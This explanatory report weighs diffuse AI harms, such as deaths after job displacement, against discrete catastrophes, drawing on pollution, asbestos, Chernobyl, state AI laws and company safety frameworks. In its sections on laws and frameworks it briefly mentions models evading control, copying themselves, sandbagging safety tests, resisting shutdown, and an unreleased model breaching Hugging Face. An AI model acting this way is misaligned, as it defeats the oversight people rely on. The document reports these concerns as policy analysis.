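# Counting diffuse statistical harms alongside discrete catastrophes in AI risk

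## What separates a diffuse statistical harm from a discrete catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) could kill many people in a single disaster, for example if someone used it to design and release a dangerous virus, or if an AI system running a power grid failed. It could also very slightly raise the risk of death for a very large number of people, for example by putting them out of work, so that somewhat more of them die each year than otherwise would. The first is a *discrete catastrophe*, meaning a sudden, time-limited event that causes very great harm and has a traceable cause. The second is a *diffuse statistical harm*, which is spread thinly over many people and years and is visible only as a higher rate of death, illness or loss.

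Most AI safety laws and company safety frameworks use thresholds designed for discrete catastrophes. Governments have counted diffuse harms from other sources, such as air pollution and workplace carcinogens, for decades. Whether they should do the same for AI depends partly on what the two kinds of harm have in common.

### Basic terms

A *hazard* is anything that may cause harm, and it need not be an event. The definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) covers any "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may cause loss of life, injury or social and economic disruption, and UNDRR lists industrial pollution alongside factory explosions. Mass *job displacement*, the involuntary loss of jobs when employers close, move or automate, could qualify under that definition. But UNDRR adds that some slow processes, such as soil degradation and sea-level rise, may be drivers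 of hazards rather than hazards themselves.

*Risk* also takes into account probability and the people in harm's way. UNDRR's entry on *Disaster risk* (2017) describes it as the potential loss over a given period, which depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are and how well they can cope. The same layoff may therefore be a small risk to a worker with savings and a serious one to a worker with none.

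*Expected deaths* are the probability of an outcome multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. A 1% chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people amounts to 10 expected deaths. Analysts use expected deaths to look ahead and *excess deaths* to look back. Excess deaths are those above the number that would have occurred without the cause under study. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimate described in *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) includes deaths from the virus and from its effects on health systems and society, minus the deaths that the pandemic averted. During lockdowns fewer people died on the roads or of seasonal flu, and a few countries had fewer deaths than expected. An excess-death figure is thus a net figure, and its accuracy depends on an estimate of what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can observe.

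Counting deaths gives a child and a ninety-year-old equal weight, while counting *life-years lost* weights each death by the years the person would otherwise have lived. That requires a baseline life expectancy, and *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000), by the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, shows how much the result can depend on which baseline is used. Suppose a hazard kills a person of 60 whose social group usually lives to 75, in a country where people usually live to 82. The loss is 22 years against the national average but 15 against the group's own, so using the group's average makes its deaths count for less because the group was already disadvantaged.

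An *identified victim* is a known person who is in danger or has suffered harm, such as a trapped miner. A *statistical victim* is someone who dies because a risk went up, but whom nobody can identify before the death and often not after it. People are more willing to help identified victims, and *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) links that tendency to a habit of favoring spending on treatment over prevention.

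Some scholars dispute whether a "statistical life" is a life at all. Heinzerling found two meanings in the literature on regulation: the life of a real but unidentified person who will die, and a sum of small risks across a population. Heinzerling argued that the second meaning fails in practice, because analysts who discount statistical lives, or adjust them for the years saved, are already treating them as lives.

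*Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) describes the difference between statistical and identified victims as a continuum that depends on information. If two people face an average added risk of 1 in 1,000 and nobody knows how the risk is divided between them, both are statistical victims. If a test then shows that one faces a risk of 2 in 1,000 and the other none, the first is closer to being an identified victim, although the expected number of deaths has not changed. The paper also notes that timing matters. Knowing the victim beforehand attracts attention and prompts a rescue, while knowing the victim afterwards may be necessary to hold a decision-maker to account.

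### Five properties that can come apart

The contrast between a discrete catastrophe and a diffuse statistical harm bundles together five properties. A catastrophe is fast, while a diffuse harm takes years. Its deaths belong to one event and not to thousands of unconnected ones. People can usually say who the victims were. *Attribution* is easier too: investigators can show that AI, or whatever else is under suspicion, caused the harm or a given share of it. And a catastrophe may do damage that a society cannot reverse, whereas a society can often stop a diffuse harm and carry on. (Every death is irreversible for the person who dies. Reversal here concerns the community.)

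Disaster specialists already have terms for some of these differences. UNDRR's entry on *Disaster* distinguishes sudden-onset disasters, such as earthquakes, from slow-onset ones, such as drought. UNDRR also distinguishes *Intensive disaster risk* (2017), which covers severe, infrequent disasters, from *Extensive disaster risk* (2017), which covers mild, frequent ones. But even extensive risk is a risk of events, such as recurring local floods, whereas a death rate that is slightly higher every year may involve no event to record.

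Nothing forces the five properties to occur together, and four well-studied hazards combine them differently.

| Case | Speed | One event? | Known victims? | Traceable cause? | Reversible for society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | Years | No | Almost none | Only as a share of deaths | Largely, with cleaner air |
| Asbestos | Decades | No | Some, after diagnosis | Yes for one cancer, as a share for others | Not for people already exposed |
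| COVID-19 | Months to years | Arguably | Roughly a third | In part | Mostly |
| Chernobyl | Hours, then decades | Yes | Very few | Yes for the accident, no for most single cancers | Only slowly |

Air pollution comes closest to a purely diffuse harm. The Health Effects Institute (2025), which publishes the annual State of Global Air report, attributed 7.9 million deaths to it in 2023, about one in eight worldwide. These people died of heart disease, diabetes, dementia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), all of which have other causes. The institute attributes about half of COPD deaths to polluted air, so the chance that pollution was responsible for a given COPD death is, on average, about one in two. The total is also uncertain. For 2021, the State of Global Air figure was 8.1 million, according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, while WHO estimated 6.6 million. These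 estimates differ by 1.5 million deaths, but both put the toll in the millions.

Asbestos kills at least as slowly but leaves clearer evidence. British industry used it widely between 1950 and 1980, and people are still dying of it. The official *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) record 2,146 deaths in 2024 from mesothelioma, a cancer mainly of the lining of the lungs, which is so closely tied to asbestos that statisticians can count the cases directly. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, but doctors usually cannot clinically distinguish those cancers from a smoker's. Statisticians therefore assume about one asbestos lung cancer for every mesothelioma, which implies over 2,000 more deaths a year, although one study of British men born in the 1940s put the ratio at only 0.55. The state compensation scheme for industrial injuries recorded just 85 new cases of asbestos-related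 lung cancer in 2024, so a count limited to recognised individual cases would miss nearly all of these victims.

Asbestos also shows that slow harms can be hard to reverse. More than 50 countries have banned it, but as WHO notes in *Asbestos* (2024), deaths continue for many years after a ban because the diseases take so long to develop. By the time such a harm shows up in the statistics, much of it may already be unavoidable.

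A pandemic is a stock example of a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes both the 1918 influenza and a future engineered pandemic as catastrophes. UNDRR nevertheless lists epidemic disease as slow-onset, and most of the COVID-19 pandemic's deaths appear only in statistics. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* gives 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, against 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The difference reflects both COVID-19 deaths that countries failed to report as such and deaths from indirect causes, such as disrupted health care. The pandemic was still too large to overlook. At the peak in 2021, deaths worldwide were 17.9% above the expected level. Life expectancy has since regained most of what it lost.

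The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident was a discrete event, but most of the deaths that scientists expect from it are statistical. In *Chernobyl* (2005), WHO reported an international team's conclusion that up to 4,000 people could eventually die of radiation exposure from the accident. By mid-2005, scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to that exposure. The Hong Kong Observatory, in *How many people died and how many more are likely to die*, breaks the total down into some 50 emergency workers, 9 children with thyroid cancer, and 3,940 projected deaths from cancer and leukaemia among about 600,000 people with higher exposure. Those projected deaths amount to roughly 1 in 150 of the people in this group, many more of whom will die of cancer for other reasons.

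The split exists because a doctor can attribute acute radiation injury to radiation if the diagnosis rules out other causes, but cannot do so with certainty for a single cancer (Muller, *Attributing health effects and inferring risks at low doses*). In *Sources, Effects and Risks of Ionizing Radiation* (2016), the UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, therefore separates attributing observed effects from inferring risks. Both are legitimate, but they produce different kinds of number, and a figure such as 4,000 combines the two kinds.

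A rule that counts only discrete catastrophes could therefore leave out a harm because it is slow, its victims are anonymous, its cause is hard to prove or society can recover from it. These reasons do not carry equal weight, since whether society can recover directly affects how bad a loss is, while the victims' anonymity mostly affects whether anyone notices it.

### Two routes to 100,000 expected deaths

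A simple calculation puts the two kinds of harm on one scale. Imagine a country of 100 million people in which some change adds 1 in 10,000 to everyone's annual risk of death:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 deaths a year, or 100,000 in a decade.

Now imagine that the same country instead faces a 1% chance, over that decade, of an event that would kill 10 million people:

0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths.

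If both risks fall evenly across the population, they are also the same for each person. An annual risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over ten years, and a 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of the population is also a 1 in 1,000 risk.

The two harms differ in how widely their death tolls could vary. If the estimate of the added risk is right and the deaths are independent of one another, the diffuse harm will kill very close to 100,000 people, with a standard deviation of only about 320. The catastrophe has a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing 10 million, which gives a standard deviation of nearly a million. Although the diffuse harm is almost certain, it would be hard to see. At the world's average death rate, a country of this size has roughly 750,000 deaths a year, so another 10,000 would be a rise of about 1.3%, small enough to be mistaken for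 ordinary variation.

Equal expected deaths do not make the two risks equally important, because the calculation leaves out several things, including how certain each estimate is. Researchers can estimate a diffuse risk from deaths that have already happened, but they may count deaths that had another cause. If only a third of the apparent effect is real, the toll falls to about 33,000. The 1% chance of catastrophe usually can't be estimated from past deaths. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 5%, the expected deaths range from 10,000 to 500,000.

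The two kinds of harm can also differ in who bears the risk. The 10,000 annual deaths could all occur in a tenth of the population facing an added risk of 1 in 1,000, and those people might be older or poorer than the rest. If they were older, those who died would lose fewer years of life, on average, than the victims of a catastrophe that struck all ages alike.

The two kinds of harm also differ in how easily a country can recover. A country that loses 100,000 people over ten years keeps functioning, but if it lost a tenth of its people at once, its hospitals, food supply or government might fail, and the toll would then exceed the initial 10 million.

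Expected deaths measure the size of a problem but not what anyone can do about it. A few AI developers might be able to halve the risk of the catastrophe with better safeguards, while reducing the diffuse harm might require changes to welfare or health care that no developer controls.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Who can prevent a harm depends on how it comes about, but the usual way of sorting AI risks captures only part of this. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that most analysts divided the risks into misuse and accidents. *Misuse* means that a person uses AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as in automated phishing. An *accident* means that a system behaves in an unintended way, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, and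 so on remedies aimed at that step, such as punishing the culprit or improving the engineering.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's third category, *structure*, concerns the way a technology changes the environment and incentives in which people act. One of their examples is the First World War. On one prominent though contested interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to the outbreak because their interlocking timetables forced states into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. Nobody misused the trains, and they worked as intended. The test Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered for such cases is whether the risk would stay about the same if a single person or company behaved differently. They suggested that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

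Job displacement, which they named as a structural case, shows why diffuse harms mostly belong here. Suppose an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI software. The software does its job well and the managers wish nobody ill. Had they held back, cheaper competitors might have taken their customers, and the jobs would have gone anyway. If some of the former staff later die earlier than they would have, there is no fault in the software to repair and no attacker to arrest. (The peace researcher Johan Galtung's term *structural violence*, for avoidable harm that arises from social arrangements and not from an attacker, covers similar ground.)

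Structural risks do not map perfectly onto diffuse harms. A structural cause can lead to a discrete catastrophe, such as nuclear war, which was Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading example: if AI made it easier to find an enemy's hidden missiles, even a defensive state might feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. A diffuse harm can also begin as an accident, as when a flawed algorithm wrongly turns down thousands of benefit claims. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, therefore recommends treating structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, rather than as a fixed list of risks. Before Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, for example, engineers had switched off an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look worse than its competitors, so the crash was partly an accident and partly a product of incentives.

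Later classifications have kept the idea under other names. Grey and Segerie use "systemic risks" for harms that emerge from AI's integration into society, with responsibility spread over many actors. They list mass unemployment among the "accumulative" ones, which build gradually and might eventually amount to a catastrophe.

Job loss is one of several AI harms that could be diffuse. Power plants and backup generators that supply data centres pollute the air, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy, gives environmental harm a sub-category. Heavy use of chatbots may affect some people's mental health. Biased software may steer patients away from care, or claimants away from benefits, an effect that shows up only in aggregate. Job loss is the best test case because it has the largest body of evidence on mortality. Long before AI was a plausible reason for layoffs, economists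 and epidemiologists were comparing mortality among laid-off workers with mortality among people who kept their jobs.

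## Which harms AI laws and company safety frameworks count

The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, and that definition determines which dangers a developer must assess and report. It excludes deaths from job displacement, partly because they have no single origin and partly because the AI involved would usually be doing lawful work. Company frameworks mostly exclude such deaths too, though in different words. Some European and international documents give more scope for counting them but do not require it.

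### Three state laws, one definition

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Which harms these duties cover depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk.

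The legal archive AGORA reproduces the law in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

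- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A diffuse harm could easily pass SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths, but the requirement that the deaths arise from "a single incident" is harder to meet. It excludes harms that have no common starting point, such as those caused by the separate decisions of thousands of employers. A harm can still qualify if it is slow, because the definition sets no deadline for the deaths. If an unsupervised AI cyberattack caused a nuclear accident like Chernobyl, cancer deaths decades later could presumably count. SB 53 does not define "incident", so a court might have to decide what the word covers.

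The definition's list of behaviours is harder to satisfy than its requirement of a single incident. Suppose a company released a model so capable that a million people lost their jobs within a week, and some died as a result. A lawyer could argue that the release was a single incident. But the definition would still not cover the deaths, however many there were, because the model would not have helped to make a weapon, committed anything resembling a crime or escaped anyone's control.

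The alternative threshold of $1 billion in property damage probably would not cover lost future wages either, even though the law includes intangible property. Legislators also excluded one purely financial loss, a fall in the value of shares, from damage to property, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill became law.

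New York now uses the same definition as California, as the law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 2026 bill that replaced the version legislators passed in 2025, has the same thresholds, "single incident" wording and three behaviours, and it also excludes losses of share value.

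Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's amended law. The law firm summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois law's definition as "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, matches California's wording on every point that matters here. Illinois is stricter about checking compliance because it requires large developers to hire independent auditors, but those auditors will review how companies manage the same narrow set of risks.

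California and New York also differ in how they review their laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law covers, not which harms. New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its annual reports, which begin in 2028.

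### What California removed, and why

An earlier draft of SB 53 covered a wider range of events. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) that the July 2025 version set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. The final law halved the number of victims required but dropped schemes and courses of conduct, so the harm must come from a single incident.

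The change matters most for drawn-out attacks. Suppose an AI system, acting without human oversight, attacked 40 hospitals over a year and each attack caused three deaths. Under the draft, all 120 deaths could have counted as the result of one course of conduct. Under the final law, each attack might be a separate incident with three deaths, far below the threshold, unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident.

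The deleted words would probably not have covered job displacement, because employers who independently decide to automate are not part of a common scheme, and the draft still required a dangerous capability.

It is not clear why legislators removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported that the bill's backers had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee mentioned narrower definitions in general but gave no reason for removing this phrase. The political climate favoured a modest bill, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. Technology industry groups also opposed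 SB 53, although the AI developer Anthropic supported it.

The legislature's findings, which AGORA reproduces with the law, refer to "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The legislators also wanted targeted rules that would balance AI's benefits against its risks without burdening smaller companies. Malicious uses and malfunctions correspond closely to misuse and accidents, the two categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe considered incomplete without a third for structural causes. The findings give reasons for acting on catastrophes but do not mention job loss, so they do not explain why the law leaves it out.

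Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in Illinois, described its purpose in similar terms. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, the senator said the aim was to have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

### Company frameworks

AI companies had begun writing safety frameworks before these laws existed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in one respect much more open to diffuse harm than the state laws. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition does not require a single incident, and "economic damage" is broader than property damage. Mass unemployment could therefore qualify, judged only by its size.

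But OpenAI reserves its closest attention for "Tracked Categories", capabilities that it measures in new models and for which it prepares safeguards. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. *Plausible*: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: tests of the model can closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could reach the scale described above.
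4. *Net new*: people could not already bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI. Tools available in 2021 are an example of the baseline.
5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people would feel the harm immediately, or it would be inevitable because no feasible measures could remedy it.

The fifth criterion is the clearest obstacle to counting job displacement, but because of the word "or", a harm that takes years can still qualify if nobody could feasibly remedy it. For instance, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it considers the risk potentially irremediable. A slow health hazard like asbestos might meet the same test, since much of the disease was already unavoidable by the time it became visible.

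Job loss is different because governments can soften its effects with measures such as unemployment benefits, health insurance and retraining. The criterion concerns only whether remedies are feasible, so a harm can fail it even if governments do nothing and thousands of people die.

Job displacement also fits the second criterion poorly. A test can show that a model does an accountant's work well, but not how many accountants will lose their jobs, let alone how many will die earlier, because those outcomes depend on employers, the wider economy and the support available to people out of work.

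OpenAI explained in a footnote that it set a high threshold for severity so that the gravest risks would receive attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. This is a good reason for a severity threshold, but it does not justify the fifth criterion, because a slow harm that killed 50,000 people would be as large as a sudden one that killed the same number.

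OpenAI's three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also has five "Research Categories" for capabilities that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking but could contribute to severe harm. These include a model's ability to copy itself and to deliberately underperform in safety tests, but none concerns employment.

OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework, though not because of slow harms. Axios reported the revision in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also found that another model, Astra, might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the revision would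 bring together its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards, and better reflect what future models can do. The existing thresholds remained in use in the meantime. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The framework's definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. Since the single incident is only an example, the definition could also cover other kinds of severe harm.

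OpenAI uses little of that room in the framework itself, which addresses four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations and election interference, is the closest to a diffuse harm. OpenAI is still working out how to assess it, and expects that monitoring models in use will often be more effective than testing them before release. Because OpenAI included a risk that it could not readily test for in advance, it is harder to argue that job displacement must be excluded simply because nobody can measure it in the laboratory.

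Google DeepMind also added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, describing the concern as additional "expected harm at severe scale" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Read literally, that phrase could cover many small harms that add up to a severe one without any single major event. But it applies only to harms caused by a model's ability to manipulate. The same update expanded the framework's treatment of AI systems that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

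The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Deaths after AI-related layoffs might be numerous enough, but the model would be a less direct cause, because an employer's decision and years of the worker's life would come between the model and each death. The third version, from February 2026, focuses on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

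### Broader lists in Europe and beyond

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The first of its two lists covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include public mental health and economic security, so a developer could reasonably consider deaths from job displacement under several headings.

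The second list contains the four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must judge whether any other risk is "systemic", which means, among other things, that it stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely. Speed and irreversibility make a risk more likely to qualify under the Code, but unlike OpenAI's fifth criterion, the Code does not require either.

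Despite the wider list, OpenAI has not added job displacement to its legal framework. The framework, which also serves as OpenAI's public summary of how it follows the Code, covers only the four categories that the Code makes compulsory. A company that wants to demonstrate compliance has little reason to add a fifth, particularly one that could draw attention to its own products' effects on employment.

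The *International AI Safety Report* covers jobs in more detail, but it only reviews evidence and imposes no duties. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to the 2026 edition. They discussed labour markets as one of the systemic risks of general-purpose AI, and covered malicious use and malfunctions in separate chapters. They found no clear effect on overall employment but some signs of weaker demand for younger workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Economists disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for those that AI replaced. The experts treated the harm as worth monitoring but did not set a level at which a developer or government should act.

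### How experts rated job loss against other risks

A 2026 Delphi study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put slow and sudden harms on the same scale. In a Delphi study, experts typically give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. This reduces the influence of the most senior or talkative participants, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

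The MIT-led study gathered judgments from 272 experts on 24 AI risks. It used a five-point severity scale covering ten kinds of harm, so an outcome could be severe because of deaths, financial losses or another kind of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

Inequality and unemployment was one of the risks to which the experts gave a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even with mitigation. Catastrophic was the top of a scale that also applied to sudden disasters, so the experts did not treat slow economic harm as a lower class of problem.

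But the result does not mean that the experts saw a 10% chance of a million deaths from unemployment. Money losses alone can reach the top level. If 2 million people each lost $50,000 in earnings, the total would be $100 billion:

2,000,000 × $50,000 = $100,000,000,000.

That loss would be serious but modest compared with the yearly output of a large economy, and it could happen without any additional deaths. Two experts could give the same rating even if one expected heavy financial losses and the other expected a million deaths. Estimating mortality from the study would require the experts' answers on deaths alone.

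The category also combines two problems, inequality and unemployment. AI could increase inequality by making shareholders richer while employment stayed high, and it could cause unemployment without much change in inequality if the job losses fell on well-paid professionals. Readers can't tell from a high rating for the pair how much concern there was about each.

The finding about mitigation is ambiguous too. Some experts may have thought that the available policies would not work, and others that governments would adopt them too late or too timidly. The first problem would require better policies, and the second more political effort. Even where the 272 experts agreed, their ratings are informed opinions about a future with no close precedent, rather than measurements.

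The study's thresholds also differ greatly from those in the state laws. Its threshold of a million deaths is 20,000 times California's threshold of 50, but its threshold of $100 billion is only 100 times California's $1 billion, so the two imply very different exchange rates between money and lives. These documents don't share a definition of "catastrophic", so the same risk can qualify under one and not another.

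### A test case: 5,000 deaths over five years

Suppose hundreds of American firms replace some of their staff with AI systems built on frontier models. The systems work as intended and the layoffs are legal. Over the next five years, the job losses cause 5,000 excess deaths. Such a small rise in the death rate would be hard to establish in practice, but this example takes the figure as correct.

| Definition | Enough harm? | Do the form and timing fit? | Does the cause fit? | Result |
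|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yes, about 100 times the threshold | No, there is no single incident | No, the models do none of the listed things | Excluded |
| SB 53 draft of July 2025 | Yes, about 50 times the threshold | Probably not, the firms have no common scheme | No, there is no dangerous capability | Excluded |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes, "thousands" of deaths | No, the harm is gradual and remedies exist | Doubtful, model tests cannot track the deaths | Excluded |
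| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Possibly, a single incident is only an example | No, layoffs are outside the four categories | Excluded in practice |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Probably | Possibly | No, nobody was manipulated | Excluded |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes, by the 2023 definition | Possibly | No, the models did not directly cause the deaths | Excluded |
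| EU Code of Practice | No fixed number | Yes, slow harms can qualify | Possibly, as a risk to public health or economic security | Left to the developer's judgment |
| MIT-led Delphi study | Not on deaths, perhaps on money | Yes | Yes, unemployment is one of the risks | Counted, but not necessarily as catastrophic |

Only the Delphi study has a death threshold that is clearly too high for the case to meet, since 5,000 is half of 1% of a million. The other exclusions depend on how the deaths came about.

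Treating each firm's layoffs as a separate incident would not bring the case within the state laws. With 250 firms, the average would be only 20 deaths each. A very large employer might exceed 50, particularly if serious illness counted as injury, but its AI system would still not have done any of the three behaviours on the list. For the same reason, legislators would have to change that list, as well as delete the words "a single incident", to bring the 5,000 deaths within the law.

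OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar in this respect. Even without the fifth criterion, the case would still have to meet the second, so OpenAI would need a test that connected a model's abilities to deaths among people who had lost their jobs. The case might also fail the fourth criterion, because employers have always been able to lay people off. OpenAI would have to decide whether only frontier AI made layoffs possible on this scale or at this cost.

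There is a practical argument for counting only the harms that these documents count. Their duties fall on AI developers, who can test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology and withhold the model if necessary. Developers do not decide how many people their customers employ, and they do not control unemployment benefits. A rule that made them responsible for every death after a layoff would require them to manage something mostly outside their power.

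This argument is stronger against requiring developers to prevent the deaths than against requiring them to disclose what they know. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that it sets no particular safety standard and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers may well have useful information about which tasks their customers are automating, even if they cannot predict how this will affect anyone's health.

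Under current laws, the 5,000 deaths would not trigger a report, but a single death could if a frontier model had escaped its developer's control and caused it. Such a death is a "critical safety incident" however many people die, and the developer would have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois. Treating these cases differently is reasonable if reporting is meant to give early warning, since one death from a model that nobody controls could be a sign of much worse to come. But the number of deaths in these reports would be a poor guide to how many people AI was killing.

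## Structural violence, or avoidable deaths without an attacker

The AI safety laws leave out deaths after layoffs partly because nobody attacks the people who die. Peace researchers have argued since the 1960s about how much the lack of an attacker should matter. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist and early leader of the field, held that a death can count as violence even if no one attacked the victim, as long as people could have avoided it. Applied to AI, his idea leads to a fairly direct argument for counting the deaths that job displacement may cause.

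### Galtung's definition

Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, defined violence as the cause of the difference between people's actual physical and mental condition and their potential condition. That potential depends on the knowledge and resources of the time. Galtung wrote that a death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century would be hard to call violence, because it might have been unavoidable, but that violence is present if someone dies of it today, despite all the medical resources in the world. Likewise, a life expectancy of 30 was not a sign of violence in the Stone Age but would be now, and earthquake deaths might count as violence once people learned how to prevent them.

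*Structural violence* is violence in which no identifiable person does the harm. Galtung considered a society violent if its upper classes live twice as long as its lower classes, even if nobody attacks anybody. The harm comes from how the society distributes income, education, medical care and, above all, the power to decide who gets them.

Galtung defined violence so broadly because he took peace to be the absence of violence. If violence meant only deliberate bodily harm, a country whose poor starved could count as peaceful. Fischer (2015), in *Structural Violence*, traced the idea to an evening in early 1969 in Varanasi, India, when Galtung sat on a flat roof thinking about the homeless people in the street and the sick people nobody cared for.

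The definition does not depend on intention. Galtung thought that moral systems aimed at intended harm risked "catching the small fry and letting the big fish loose", but added that it would be equally mistaken to attend only to structural violence. He also suggested that structural violence escapes notice because it continues at much the same rate and people come to see it as natural, whereas the toll of war rises and falls sharply. A small, permanent rise in a country's death rate would be easy to overlook for the same reason.

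### Engels, Farmer and Nixon

The German socialist Friedrich Engels had made a similar charge in 1845, when his *Condition of the Working Class in England* accused English society of "social murder", a phrase borrowed from workers' newspapers. Part of his evidence was that about 1 in 33 people died each year in Manchester and its surroundings, compared with about 1 in 45 in England and Wales as a whole. Those figures don't show how much of the difference came from low wages and how much from foul water or infection.

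Engels set a stricter test than Galtung later did. He called such deaths murder, and not merely manslaughter, because society knew that thousands would die and let the conditions continue. Unemployment was among those conditions. Engels asked who could guarantee a worker a living if his employer dismissed him tomorrow, in a passage that Tribune magazine reprinted as *Friedrich Engels on Social Murder* (2021).

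The physician Paul Farmer brought Galtung's idea into medicine. In *Structural Violence and Clinical Medicine* (2006), Farmer, Nizeye and colleagues used the term for social arrangements that put people in harm's way, and described what happened when health workers changed them. In Baltimore in the early 1990s, black patients with HIV were less likely than white patients to have received antiretroviral drugs by the time they first reached a specialist clinic. Clinicians there removed some financial barriers and made care more convenient, and within a few years the racial and economic gaps in outcomes had largely disappeared among the patients they studied. In rural Haiti, the charity Partners In Health found that drugs, infant formula and clean water could cut the share of infected mothers who passed HIV to their babies from as much as 25–40% to as little as 2%.

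These results came from working programmes, some of which Farmer and colleagues ran, and not from randomised trials. They still show how to test whether a death was avoidable, by changing the arrangement and seeing whether fewer people die. Nobody had to abolish poverty first. Farmer and colleagues remarked that calling poverty the root cause of tuberculosis had not achieved much, but that doctors do know how to cure the disease.

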